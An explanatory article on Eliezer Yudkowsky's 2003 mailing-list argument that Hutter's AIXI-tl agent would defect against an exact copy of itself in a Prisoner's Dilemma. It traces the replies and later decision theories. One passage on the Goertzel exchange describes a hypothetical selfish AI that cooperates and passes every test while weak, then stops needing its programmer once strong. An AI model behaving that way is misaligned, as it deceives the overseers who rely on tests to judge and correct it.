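# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2003 argument that AIXI-tl fails against copies of itself

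## AIXI, AIXI-tl and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In early 2003, on the artificial general intelligence (AGI) mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI-tl, an agent design that Marcus Hutter had proved optimal in a certain sense, fails when its environment contains an exact copy of itself. His test case was a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. He argued that a human mind running as a computer program could reason its way to cooperating with its own copy, while AIXI-tl would defect and end up with less.

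Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit. Hutter worked at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, and wanted to define mathematically what the best possible agent would do if it started with no knowledge of its world. The resulting agent, AIXI, can never be run because it needs unlimited computing power. In the wiki entry *AIXI*, last revised in 2017, Yudkowsky and Muhia call it the "perfect rolling sphere" of agent theory, an idealization like the frictionless objects in school physics. AIXI-tl is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI.

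### How AIXI chooses

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2007), a technical report dated January 2003 that later became a book chapter, divides time into numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. One of Hutter's examples is a series of chess games with one move per cycle and a reward only for a win, where an agent that considered only its next reward would play very badly.

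If the agent knew how the environment worked, it could in principle search through all its possible behaviors and pick the best. AIXI has no such knowledge, so it considers every program that might be the environment. In cycle $k$ it outputs

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big(r_k + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

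The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that takes a sequence of actions as input and outputs a sequence of percepts, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. These weights make up the universal prior, which Hutter adapted from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. They favor simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones.

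AIXI learns through the condition under the last sum, which restricts the sum to programs that output exactly the given percepts in response to the given actions. Part of that history has already happened by cycle $k$, so the condition permanently excludes any program that would have produced a different past.

The bracket in the middle is the total reward still to come. Each sum averages that total over the percepts the environment might return. Each later maximum represents a choice the agent will make after seeing the percepts up to that point, which is why sums and maxima alternate. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, looking three cycles ahead means evaluating 64 branches.

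Hutter showed that if the real environment follows some computable probability distribution, predictions made with the universal prior converge to the true probabilities. This result covers the actions the agent actually takes, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Hutter could prove less about how good the actions themselves are. In his report, he stated that AIXI is "universally optimal" only as an expectation. He did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This turned out to be a weak result, since *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

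### How AIXI-tl is built

AIXI is uncomputable because its formula covers infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to determine which will finish. The obvious fix is to keep the formula but allow only short, fast environment programs. Hutter analyzed this version and found it useless in practice. In chess, it would beat any brute-force player of a given speed, but it would need an enormous amount of computation to do so, and brute-force players of reasonable speed play poorly.

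AIXI-tl therefore searches through agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that reads the history so far and outputs an action together with a number $w$, its estimate of its future reward. AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without some check, a worthless program could win every cycle by printing a huge number. Hutter therefore admits only programs for which there is a formal proof that $w$ never exceeds the program's real expected reward, which is the average over all environments consistent with the history, weighted by the universal prior. Nobody can compute this average exactly, but running more environment programs for longer gives increasingly close lower bounds, so there are programs with estimates that provably never exceed it.

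The algorithm has three settings: a maximum program length $l$, a maximum number $t$ of computation steps per cycle, and a proof length $l_P$. The first three steps below happen once, and the rest happen in every cycle.

1. List all binary strings of length $l_P$ and read each as a possible proof. Keep every program that one of them proves never to overrate itself.
2. Throw out the programs longer than $l$ bits.
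3. Cap the remaining programs at $t$ steps per cycle. A program that has not finished by then gets an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. Run all of them on the full history, including actions that came from other programs.
5. Output the action with the highest estimate, read the percept, and go back to step 4.

Hutter's optimality theorem applies to any program that is tl-bounded (at most $l$ bits long, using at most $t$ steps per cycle) and has a proof of the required kind no longer than $l_P$. For every possible history, AIXI-tl's estimate is at least as high as that program's. Hutter calls this relation "effectively more or equally intelligent". AIXI-tl's computation time is of order $t \cdot 2^l$ per cycle, after a one-time setup of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. For 100-bit programs, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

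The theorem compares estimates of expected reward under the universal prior, not the rewards two agents would collect in a particular world, so a tl-bounded program could well do better than AIXI-tl in some world without contradicting it. Hutter also concedes that a program might act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high estimate in reasonable time, or that the proof it needs might be too long or might not exist.

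People tended to state the result more broadly. One message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, an undated collection of list posts on Hutter's website, describes AIXI-tl as provably as intelligent as any other program up to the length limit, give or take constant factors. Hutter's own abstract is about as broad, describing AIXI-tl as "effectively more intelligent than any other time t and length l bounded agent". Yudkowsky's challenge applies most directly to this broad reading.

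AIXI-tl needs far more than $t$ steps per cycle, so it is not itself tl-bounded. Its candidates therefore never include AIXI-tl or a copy of it.

### An environment on the other side of a tape

In April 2002 Hutter had introduced the theory to another mailing list, saying that it assumed only that the environment is a sample from a computable but unknown probability distribution. The cryptographer Wei Dai quoted this remark in his reply, *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002), and summarized the model for the other readers as two computers that communicate, one for the intelligent being and one for the environment.

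In his report, Hutter also assumes that the agent and the environment interact only through actions and percepts. He models them as two Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share one tape for actions and another for percepts, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot read.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating the player. A real machine would not be separate from its environment in this way. *The Problem with AIXI*, a critical essay, notes that a running AIXI-tl would be a physical object, which the world could alter in ways that never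 show up as percepts.

The 2003 argument relies on a limit on what an environment program $q$ receives, rather than on damage to the hardware. The program takes the agent's actions as input and nothing else about the agent. Suppose the world contains a second instance of the agent's program, running on the same inputs. The two outputs will match because they come from the same computation, not because of a signal on either shared tape, and the diagram has nowhere other than the tapes to record the connection.

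The official assumption still holds in this case for AIXI-tl, because the agent is computable and a world that runs a second copy can be computable too. Unbounded AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a world containing another AIXI is not among its hypotheses. (Reflective oracles, a hypothetical device from later work, remove that mismatch.) Because Yudkowsky targets AIXI-tl, defenders cannot reply that the case violates the assumption.

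### Games against another player

Hutter's report treats the other player in a game as part of the environment. Its detailed treatment covers strictly competitive games with alternating moves, such as chess. If the opponent plays perfectly and the agent knows this, the agent's formula reduces to perfect play too. AIXI has to learn the rules from its rewards, which requires repeated games because a single game gives its only informative reward at the end. Against a weak opponent, AIXI should learn to exploit the weakness, which the textbook strategy for perfect players would not do.

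Hutter proposes to imitate simultaneous moves by withholding the agent's current action from the environment until the agent has received its percept. The probability of that percept then does not depend on the current action, so a payoff that depends on both moves has to arrive a cycle later. Hutter adds that the situation still differs from game theory because the environment is not a second player pursuing its own utility.

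The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game of this simultaneous kind. In the version told in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by Yudkowsky, the police hold two partners in crime, each facing a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two years to the partner's. Each has to decide alone, once, with no way to communicate or to reconsider. Staying silent counts as cooperating and testifying as defecting. With points instead of prison years, a common set of payoffs is this one, with the row player's payoff first:

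| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard argument for defecting is that it brings more whatever the other player does, so there is no need to guess their choice. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, it brings 1 instead of 0. More generally, if the other player cooperates with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $1 + 4p$ for defecting and $3p$ for cooperating, so defecting is better by $1 + p$. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

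The argument uses the same value of $p$ in both calculations. That seems right for two strangers, but it is much less obvious when the other player is an exact copy, a second running instance of the same program with the same inputs and therefore the same output. Two of the four cells are then impossible, so the players get either 3 each or 1 each. Yudkowsky's human contestant is an upload, a human mind run as a computer program, so that it can face a copy of itself on the same terms as an AI.

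In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that players who know they reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. He called this superrationality, and it recommends cooperating here. Most game theorists did not accept it. In a May 2003 exchange, the programmer Hal Finney explained that, in their view, cooperating is irrational even though it may well lead to a greater payoff. Yudkowsky (2003) quotes and disputes this in *Re: Status of Superrationality*.

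Finney compared the case to Newcomb's paradox, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds the small sum to whatever is in the closed one, yet the people who take only the closed box end up with more money.

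Philosophers had by then developed two rules that give different answers in such cases. Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause, and holds fixed whatever the action cannot physically influence. That includes the copy's move, so defecting keeps its advantage of $1 + p$ and the rule recommends it. Evidential decision theory values an action by how good the world is expected to be given that the action is taken. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability $s$, whichever choice it is. Cooperating is then worth $3s$ and defecting $5 - 4s$, so cooperating is better when $s$ is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. With an exact copy, $s$ is 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

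AIXI's formula follows the causal rule because it treats an action as an input to each program $q$, not as evidence about which $q$ is the true one. Wyeth and Hutter describe its mixture of environments as "explicitly causal" and contrast it with a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts actions and percepts together. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that action was likely, which makes it a kind of evidential decision-maker.

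## The 2003 challenge and the replies on the mailing list

Yudkowsky described the task's properties to the mailing list before revealing the task itself. It would be intuitively fair, people could physically build it, and it would resemble important real-world situations. A human could solve it using a kind of rational thought that AIXI-tl could not use. The only measure of performance would be reward.

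Yudkowsky conceded a good deal with that last condition. His main worry about advanced AI was "Friendliness", his word for whether its goals and actions would be good for people. An agent could collect all the reward on offer and still fail badly at that. He set this worry aside here, so AIXI-tl had to fail at collecting reward, the one thing Hutter designed it to do.

### Legg's guess

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, tried to guess the task. He suggested that the examiner might give AIXI a series of mathematical statements, including some like those in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and reward it for correctly judging whether each was true. Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human mathematicians, unlike machines, can see that such statements are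 true. Legg suspected that his guess was too close to Penrose's argument, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant something else.

Yudkowsky thought that Gödel's theorem gives humans no advantage over AIXI-tl. The theorem shows that a system's Gödel statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional itself. People believe the system is consistent because nobody has found a contradiction in it so far, and AIXI-tl can also do this kind of induction from experience. He expected AIXI-tl to infer ordinary rules of proof from the first few theorems, lose some reward over a Gödel statement, and then switch to more complex rules that marked such statements true. In the limit, it would learn the examiner's method of marking.

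He thought it would do far better than people. Someone who had scored well by answering "true" to a series of Gödel statements would probably also answer "true" to one about themselves, such as "this person will never call this sentence true", and so make it false.

This reply goes somewhat beyond what Hutter proved about AIXI-tl, because it assumes that the programs that learn the examiner's method also come with the required proofs. But it shows that Yudkowsky was not claiming that humans have some general insight that machines lack.

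### Each contestant against its own copy

The challenge consists of two separate matches, each a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In one, AIXI-tl plays against an exact copy of itself. In the other, an uploaded human plays against an exact copy of that upload. No player has to read its opponent's source code. If the uploads cooperate and the AIXI-tls defect, each upload gets 3 points and each AIXI-tl gets 1.

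The upload gains only because it plays against a copy of itself. Against an AIXI-tl that defects, it could get at most 1, by defecting too. Both matches use the same procedure, which runs a program twice on the same inputs and assigns payoffs according to the two moves. This answers the possible objection that the contestants are not taking the same test because AIXI-tl has the harder opponent. The payoffs do not depend on what the program is or how it reached its move, which rules out an environment designed to detect AIXI-tl and lower its payoff.

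Another objection is that any agent does badly in some game. An agent willing to cooperate with its copies gains nothing from this in most games, and it loses points against an opponent that only looks like a copy. This is a good reason not to rank agents by a single game, but one fair counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that AIXI-tl outperforms every program within its limits.

The result also depends on who gets uploaded. A game theorist who accepts the standard argument for defecting will defect, and so will the copy, so each will get 1 point, like the AIXI-tls. In *Status of Superrationality*, Yudkowsky (2003) maintained that any sane person who was not a game theorist would take the actions he considered rational. But the challenge requires only one upload that cooperates and fits within the limits $l$ and $t$.

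### Goertzel's doubts, and the point of arguing about AIXI

Yudkowsky told Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, that there were physically realizable problems that humans could easily solve for maximum reward but that AIXI, as far as he could tell, could not solve even in principle. Goertzel answered, "I don't see this, nor do I believe it". Yudkowsky replied that he had spotted the flaw when he read AIXI's definition, using an unpublished idea called "Golden correlations" that he had explained to only two other people. The game against a copy was an example that others could check without knowing the theory.

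Their underlying disagreement was about safety. Goertzel expected to learn how to give an AI good morals by building and experimenting with AI systems, though he allowed that a systematic theory might prove necessary. Yudkowsky thought experience would not reliably show when a theory was needed. He imagined a programmer who builds a completely selfish AI, believing that self-interest is the basis of morality and that AIs improve slowly. While the AI is weak, cooperating with the programmer serves its interests, so every test goes well. The programmer discovers the mistake only after the AI is strong enough not to need anyone's cooperation.

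Yudkowsky used AIXI because it is completely specified. He complained that when he pointed out a flaw in someone's informal design, they could always say that another component would handle it. He gave the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as an example. When Yudkowsky argued that reinforcement alone would not make an AI safe, Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had overlooked the algorithm for assigning credit over time. Nobody can add a component to AIXI during an argument, so a prediction about what it will do is either right or wrong.

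Yudkowsky proposed using AIXI for practice. He asked whether Goertzel would admit that he was not yet ready to build an AI smarter than people if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and Goertzel had not foreseen it. Goertzel could continue working on Novamente in the meantime. Yudkowsky also suggested a smaller exercise, which involved taking any mental ability you have programmed and seeing whether you can tell at once how AIXI would acquire it.

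Goertzel said he was short of time. He was typing between other jobs, had to leave for a funding meeting in half an hour, and had a paper on gene networks to finish. He said that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments did not show what his team would notice about Novamente, a system they understood much better. Yudkowsky answered that being busy does not make ignorance less dangerous and was a reason for Goertzel to wait.

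Goertzel was right that a flaw in AIXI-tl does not show that Novamente has the same flaw. The copy game was also not about safety. At most, it could show that Yudkowsky was able to read a design and say where it would fail, which was some reason to take his other warnings seriously. He continued to use AIXI for this purpose, and later wrote that people who cannot picture this idealized case will not understand more complicated ones (Yudkowsky, 2015).

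### Why the optimality proof does not cover the case

Hutter's theorem compares estimates, not points won, so AIXI-tl could have the highest estimate after every possible history and still get 1 point while the uploads get 3.

AIXI-tl's candidate programs cannot work out what the copy will do because each has far less time than AIXI-tl needs to run. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, AIXI-tl has to run up to about $2^{20}$ candidates, or roughly a million, for 1,000 steps each, which takes about a billion steps. A candidate that tried to run the copy would run out of time after about a millionth of the job. Raising $t$ does not help, because the copy then needs proportionally more steps, and raising $l$ widens the gap. One contributor to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* thought the exponent could be small enough in practice for human-level AI on silicon, but a small exponent would only narrow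 the gap.

But an upload cannot simulate its copy either. It would have to run a whole human mind inside its own thoughts, at full speed, while that mind tried to do the same. The upload can decide without a simulation, by reasoning briefly about the copy. It knows that the other player is the same program with the same inputs, so it concludes that their moves will match. It then cooperates, because mutual cooperation earns it 3 points and mutual defection earns it 1.

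Simulating the copy would not help AIXI-tl much either. If a candidate could run the copy to the end, it would have the copy's move as a given, and defecting scores higher against either move. The candidate would recommend defecting, and so would its counterpart inside the copy. A shortage of computing time is therefore not enough to explain why AIXI-tl would defect.

A sufficiently short and fast upload could be one of AIXI-tl's candidates. Suppose it has the required proof and recommends cooperating because the copy will cooperate too. It is right about the copy, because if its estimate is the highest in one machine, it is also the highest in the other, and both machines will follow its advice. But the upload cannot use this argument to raise its estimate, which must stay below the expected reward under the universal prior. The environment programs in that prior receive only the agent's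 action, so the match between the two machines affects the estimate only if some environment program happens to reproduce that match.

### Whether the Bayesian rule defects

A very simple program, called the copying hypothesis, does reproduce it by returning the agent's own move as the other player's move. The hypothesis gets the mechanism wrong, because the real copy does not receive the agent's move and repeat it, but it correctly predicts that the moves will match.

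Let $w$ be the weight of the copying hypothesis. Suppose that under all the other hypotheses taken together, the other player cooperates with probability $q$ whatever the agent does. With the usual payoffs, the expected rewards are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3w + 3q(1-w) \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } w + (1+4q)(1-w)$$

Cooperating is better when

$$w > \frac{1+q}{3+q}$$

The threshold is 1/3 if the other player would otherwise always defect, about 0.43 if $q$ is one half, and 1/2 if the other player would otherwise always cooperate. AIXI's rule therefore defects unless the copying hypothesis has at least a third to a half of the total weight, depending on the case, which is a large share for one hypothesis among infinitely many.

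The relative lengths of the remaining programs can determine whether the agent cooperates. Suppose only two programs are left, one that copies the agent's move and one that always defects, and let $w$ be the weight on the copying program. If they are equally long, $w$ is 1/2 and the agent cooperates. If the copying program is one bit longer, $w$ is 1/3 and the two actions tie. If it is two bits longer, $w$ is 1/5 and the agent defects. The program that always defects can ignore its input, so it is probably shorter in most programming languages, but this depends on the language that defines the prior.

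Better information about the experiment may not help the agent. Suppose it has seen the laboratory and knows that the other player is a machine built to the same plans. An accurate program for that world would calculate the other machine's move from the state of its hardware, while treating the agent's own move as an outside input. The other machine's move would then stay the same whichever action the agent considers, so defecting would score higher. An upload with the same information would become more confident about cooperating.

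This analysis applies to the Bayesian rule in AIXI's formula, but AIXI-tl never calculates $w$. It follows the candidate with the highest provable estimate, and the estimates for cooperating and for defecting may fall short of the true expected values by different amounts. Predicting what AIXI-tl would do for particular values of $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ requires knowing which candidates have proofs, which nobody on the list examined. The defection Yudkowsky predicted is plausible for a single game, but nobody there derived it from the algorithm.

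### Repeated games against a copy

The agent can learn over many rounds. In each round both players get 3 or both get 1, so the agent and its copy receive the same inputs. Their moves therefore always match, and no round contradicts the copying hypothesis.

If the agent varies its moves, the evidence for copying builds up quickly. Suppose a rival hypothesis, that the other player tosses a fair coin each round, starts with 1,024 times the weight of the copying hypothesis. Each matching move halves that ratio. After nine rounds the copying hypothesis has a third of the weight, below the threshold of 0.43. After ten it has half, so the agent cooperates.

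Yudkowsky's answer to Legg supports the same conclusion. He expected AIXI-tl to learn whatever process handed out the rewards, provided that a program within its limits could imitate that process. No such program could run AIXI-tl itself, which is too slow, but imitating its side of this game takes almost no computation. According to *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, an agent of this type cannot identify the computer running its code as itself, yet in certain circumstances it could learn to defend itself. Likewise, the agent could learn to cooperate with a copy without knowing that the other player was a copy.

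However, the players can get stuck defecting. If both have defected in every round so far, the copying hypothesis and the hypothesis that the other player always defects have both predicted every move, and more rounds of mutual defection will not change their relative weights. An agent could distinguish the two only by cooperating, but if it expects the other player to defect, it also expects cooperating to lower its reward.

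How serious this is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose these two hypotheses are the only ones left and $n$ rounds remain. The agent can defect throughout, for a certain total of $n$. Or it can cooperate once as an experiment. If the other player matches, the agent goes on cooperating and gets $3n$ in total. If not, it gets 0 for that round, goes back to defecting, and ends with $n - 1$. The experiment is worth making when

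$$3nw + (n-1)(1-w) > n, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > \frac{1}{2n+1}$$

With one round left, the threshold is 1/3, as before. With 100 rounds left, it is 1/201, or about half a percent. With 1,000 rounds left, the experiment is still worth trying even if the copying program is ten bits longer than its rival. The experiment also succeeds, because the copy tries it in the same round. AIXI adds up rewards over its whole lifetime, so it has a strong incentive to experiment early in a long series.

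If both players had always cooperated, the agent would be tempted to try defecting. The rival hypothesis is then that the other player always cooperates, which would make defecting worth 5 points a round. By the same method, a single trial defection raises the agent's expected score whenever $w$ is below $n/(n+1)$. The copy defects too, so both players get 1 point instead of 3, and the agent rules out the rival hypothesis. It then has good reason to cooperate in every remaining round, including the last, where a player should defect according to the standard argument.

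The real agent considers many more hypotheses than these. One might be that a single act of cooperation will end all reward forever, and an agent that gave this enough weight would never try cooperating. Later theorems on bad priors made this kind of worry precise. General guarantees about learning do not settle whether the agent would cooperate. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, compared a Bayesian learner with one that combines the advice of a pool of experts, in repeated games with two players and two moves each. Both methods have strong guarantees for long-run performance, but they played quite differently.

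So in a long series of simple games, the claim that AIXI could not succeed "even in principle" looks too strong. It is more plausible when the two machines receive different inputs. Suppose the experimenters show each machine a different card before every round, and the payoffs depend on the cards as well as the moves. The same program can respond differently to different cards, so the two moves no longer have to match. Experience may therefore refute the copying hypothesis. To predict the other machine's move, a candidate would have to work out what AIXI-tl does on seeing the other card, which it cannot do within its time limit. It could still learn regularities over many rounds, whereas an upload could start on the first round by asking what it would do if shown the other card.

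## From the Golden Law to timeless decision theory, 2003 to 2014

Yudkowsky had told Goertzel that AIXI's decision process could not handle "Golden correlations". He explained the theory behind that phrase in a reply to Wei Dai on the same list. Yudkowsky had called superrationality important because he suspected it was much more common among superhuman minds than among people. Dai answered that, as far as he knew, game theorists did not generally accept it as a valid principle, and asked why such minds would be expected to use it.

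### The Golden Law

Yudkowsky replied with a principle he called the Golden Law, by analogy with the Golden Rule. Its descriptive half is that the same decision process gives the same output wherever it runs, and that sufficiently similar processes give correlated outputs. These are evidently the Golden correlations. The prescriptive half is that, given such correlations, an agent should evaluate an action on the assumption that every sufficiently similar run of its decision process, past, present or future, also produces that action.

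Against an exact copy, the law therefore recommends cooperating, which earns 3 points instead of 1. Yudkowsky stressed that this is not altruism, since the agent may care only about its own points. An altruist who adds up both players' points would cooperate with anyone, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. A selfish follower of the Golden Law would defect against a stranger whose move was unrelated to its own.

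A causal decision theorist can accept that both runs will make the same move and still defect. The dispute is over whether an agent should treat its choice as settling the other run's move. AIXI has trouble with both ideas, because its environment programs receive the agent's action as an outside input and no other information about the agent.

In May 2003, Yudkowsky passed on a simpler rule from Dai. An agent choosing between A and B compares the state of the multiverse given that it chooses A with the state given that it chooses B. This rule needs no separate law about similar processes, because conditioning on the choice already accounts for whatever the agent knows about them. It gives the same answer as the Golden Law against an exact copy, but it is close to evidential decision theory and shares that theory's difficulties.

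Dai (2003) pointed out in *Parallel Universes* that choosing on behalf of all one's copies also changes how an agent should use evidence. Suppose a computer prints the millionth binary digit of pi, but prints it wrongly in 1 percent of the branches of the multiverse. You see a 0 and have to guess the true digit, with a reward for a right answer and a punishment for a wrong one. Someone who cares only about their own future updates on the printout and becomes 99 percent sure of 0, while someone choosing for all copies stays at 50 percent but notes that 99 percent of the copies see a 0 if the digit is 0, and only 1 percent do if it is 1.

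Both ways of reasoning lead to a guess of 0 here. Doing both calculations would be a mistake, because it counts the printout twice. If declining to guess were allowed, the correct policy would be to guess unless the punishment was more than 99 times as bad as the reward was good. Counting the printout twice would raise that limit to 9,801 times. Dai found the second way of reasoning "very alien" and was not sure that any human could practice it in daily life.

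### Finney's case for defecting

Hal Finney, who had told Yudkowsky that cooperating stays irrational even if it pays more, was open to some arguments of this kind. In *SSA and game theory*, Finney (2002) discussed a version of Newcomb's paradox in which the experimenter runs the subject's mind twice and fills the boxes according to the first run. The subject cannot tell which run it is in, so there is a 50 percent chance that its decision causes the box to be filled. Finney thought this might justify taking one box even on causal grounds. With $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other, taking one box would bring an expected $500,000 at an expected cost of $500, as long as the subject in the first run cares what the second run collects.

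That approach doesn't work in the game against a copy. The two copies run side by side and neither one's move causes the other's, so it makes no difference which one the player is.

Finney (2006), in *Superrationality*, made a full case against Hofstadter's principle, relying mainly on its reception. Hofstadter's friends would follow the argument until the last step, then conclude that since the other player was going to cooperate, they should defect and do really well. Economists had ignored the principle for twenty years. Accepting it would also mean giving up the rule that a player never picks a dominated option (one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do).

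Finney also offered a logical rebuttal, though he put less weight on it. He argued that symmetry shows only that two rational players will make the same move, which they also do if both defect. In his view, cooperating was never a real option for them, because it is dominated by defecting.

The poor reception is weak evidence about exact copies, because Hofstadter's friends were different people, and one of them could defect while another cooperated. If a player defects against an exact copy, the copy defects too. The rebuttal depends on the order in which one rules out options. If one starts with dominated moves, only defecting is left. But if one first rules out the impossible outcomes, where the copies move differently, the choice is between 3 points each for cooperating and 1 point each for defecting, and defecting no longer dominates. Whether to apply dominance first is the point in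 dispute, so Finney needed a reason for doing so.

Finney had once acted on the principle anyway. In the "Luring Lottery" that Hofstadter ran in his magazine column, readers sent in numbers, and the prize was a million dollars divided by the sum of all the entries. Finney estimated that 100,000 readers were taking part and worked out that each should enter the number 1 with a probability of one in 100,000, and otherwise stay out. He made up a five-digit number, opened a book of random numbers with his eyes closed, and put a finger on the page. The number there did not match his, so he did not enter, but other readers sent in enormous numbers.

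### Timeless decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) rebuilt the Golden Law using causal networks, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. The main example has two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. They will show their answers at the same moment, so no signal can travel between them in time. You have checked both, transistor by transistor, but have not done the multiplication. Someone trustworthy tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

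You would give each answer a 50 percent probability on each screen. Once you know the full physical state of both calculators, an ordinary causal network treats their results as independent. The chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 25 percent. A ticket paying $100 in that case would be worth $25, but no sensible person would pay even ten cents for it.

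Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both screens. He meant the node to represent the reasoner's uncertainty about a mathematical fact, not a physical influence on the screens. Someone who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would not need it. AIXI doesn't need it either, because it has unlimited computing power and so is uncertain only about which program is the real environment, not about what a given program will output.

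The second addition is to treat the agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation. In the game against a copy, a single node represents that computation and has arrows to both players' moves. The agent works out how good the world would be for each possible output of that node and returns the best one, so it cooperates. Under the standard causal method, the agent would disconnect its move from everything that determines it and vary that move alone, without changing the copy's move.

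This also separates the theory from Dai's simpler rule. Yudkowsky imagined a study in which 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A gene turns out to cause both the chewing and the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum is evidence that you carry the gene, so under a simple evidential rule you should avoid it, although some defenders of evidential theory deny that their version implies this. In Yudkowsky's network, the output of your decision computation has no effect on whether you carry the gene, so you should chew.

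The method also extends to a player who is only probably a copy. The probability that the other player runs the same computation must then pass the same threshold, between a third and a half, that the weight of the copying hypothesis must pass in AIXI's formula. A timeless agent can raise this probability to nearly 1 by inspecting the other machine before the first move, whereas AIXI's weight depends on the length of a program and on how well that program has predicted the past.

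Yudkowsky put off a formal statement of the theory's algorithm and did not say how an agent should assign probabilities to the outputs of computations it has not run. He also acknowledged a central oddity in the theory, which is that a deterministic agent has only one possible output and so imagines logically impossible worlds when it considers alternatives. He defended this by arguing that a timeless agent does not yet know which of these worlds are impossible, whereas a causal agent facing its copy imagines the same computation giving two different answers, which it could know to be impossible.

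Many decision theorists still hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejected functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed from timeless decision theory. Schwarz had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors then turned it down.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that programs can cooperate without being copies, provided they can read each other's source code. One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different ways and even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem,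 which says that if a formal system proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it also proves the statement itself. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The 2003 challenge was less demanding, since an upload needs to know only that the other player is its copy.

### AIXI in the mirror

Yudkowsky once said that AIXI was "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power, because it could not recognize itself in a mirror. In 2011 a reader of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, asked whether he had published his planned critique of AIXI. Another reader pointed to the 2003 mailing-list thread, and an argument followed about whether the thread proved anything.

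One commenter objected that Yudkowsky judged minds on a "cherry-picked selection of games", and that other games would make the same abilities useless or harmful. The reply was that the Prisoner's Dilemma was hardly cherry-picked, because it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

That reply is weak because the standard game does not specify that the players are copies. The 2010 paper contains a better reply. Yudkowsky limited his claims there to problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. The game against a copy meets this condition.

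In another LessWrong discussion, Dai said that causal decision theory was too poorly defined to implement, because its supporters disagreed about how to calculate what an action would cause. A defender of AIXI offered it as a counterexample. Dai agreed that it might be an instance of causal decision theory, but said its other problems had kept him from taking it seriously as a candidate. AIXI avoids the difficulty Dai described because it treats whatever changes with its input to the environment as an effect. One commenter saw this as a symptom of AIXI's inability to model itself, since causality will naturally look fundamental to an agent that thinks it can intervene from outside the system.

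Rob Bensinger took up the point about self-models in *The Problem with AIXI* (March 2014), a dialogue between himself, arguing largely on Yudkowsky's behalf, and a fictional defender of AIXI named Xia. People regard themselves as one mind among many, so someone who sees another person take a drug or suffer brain damage can infer what would happen to their own mind. Bensinger argued that AIXI cannot do this, and that if two physically identical AIXI agents met, neither could draw direct conclusions about its own computations from the other's.

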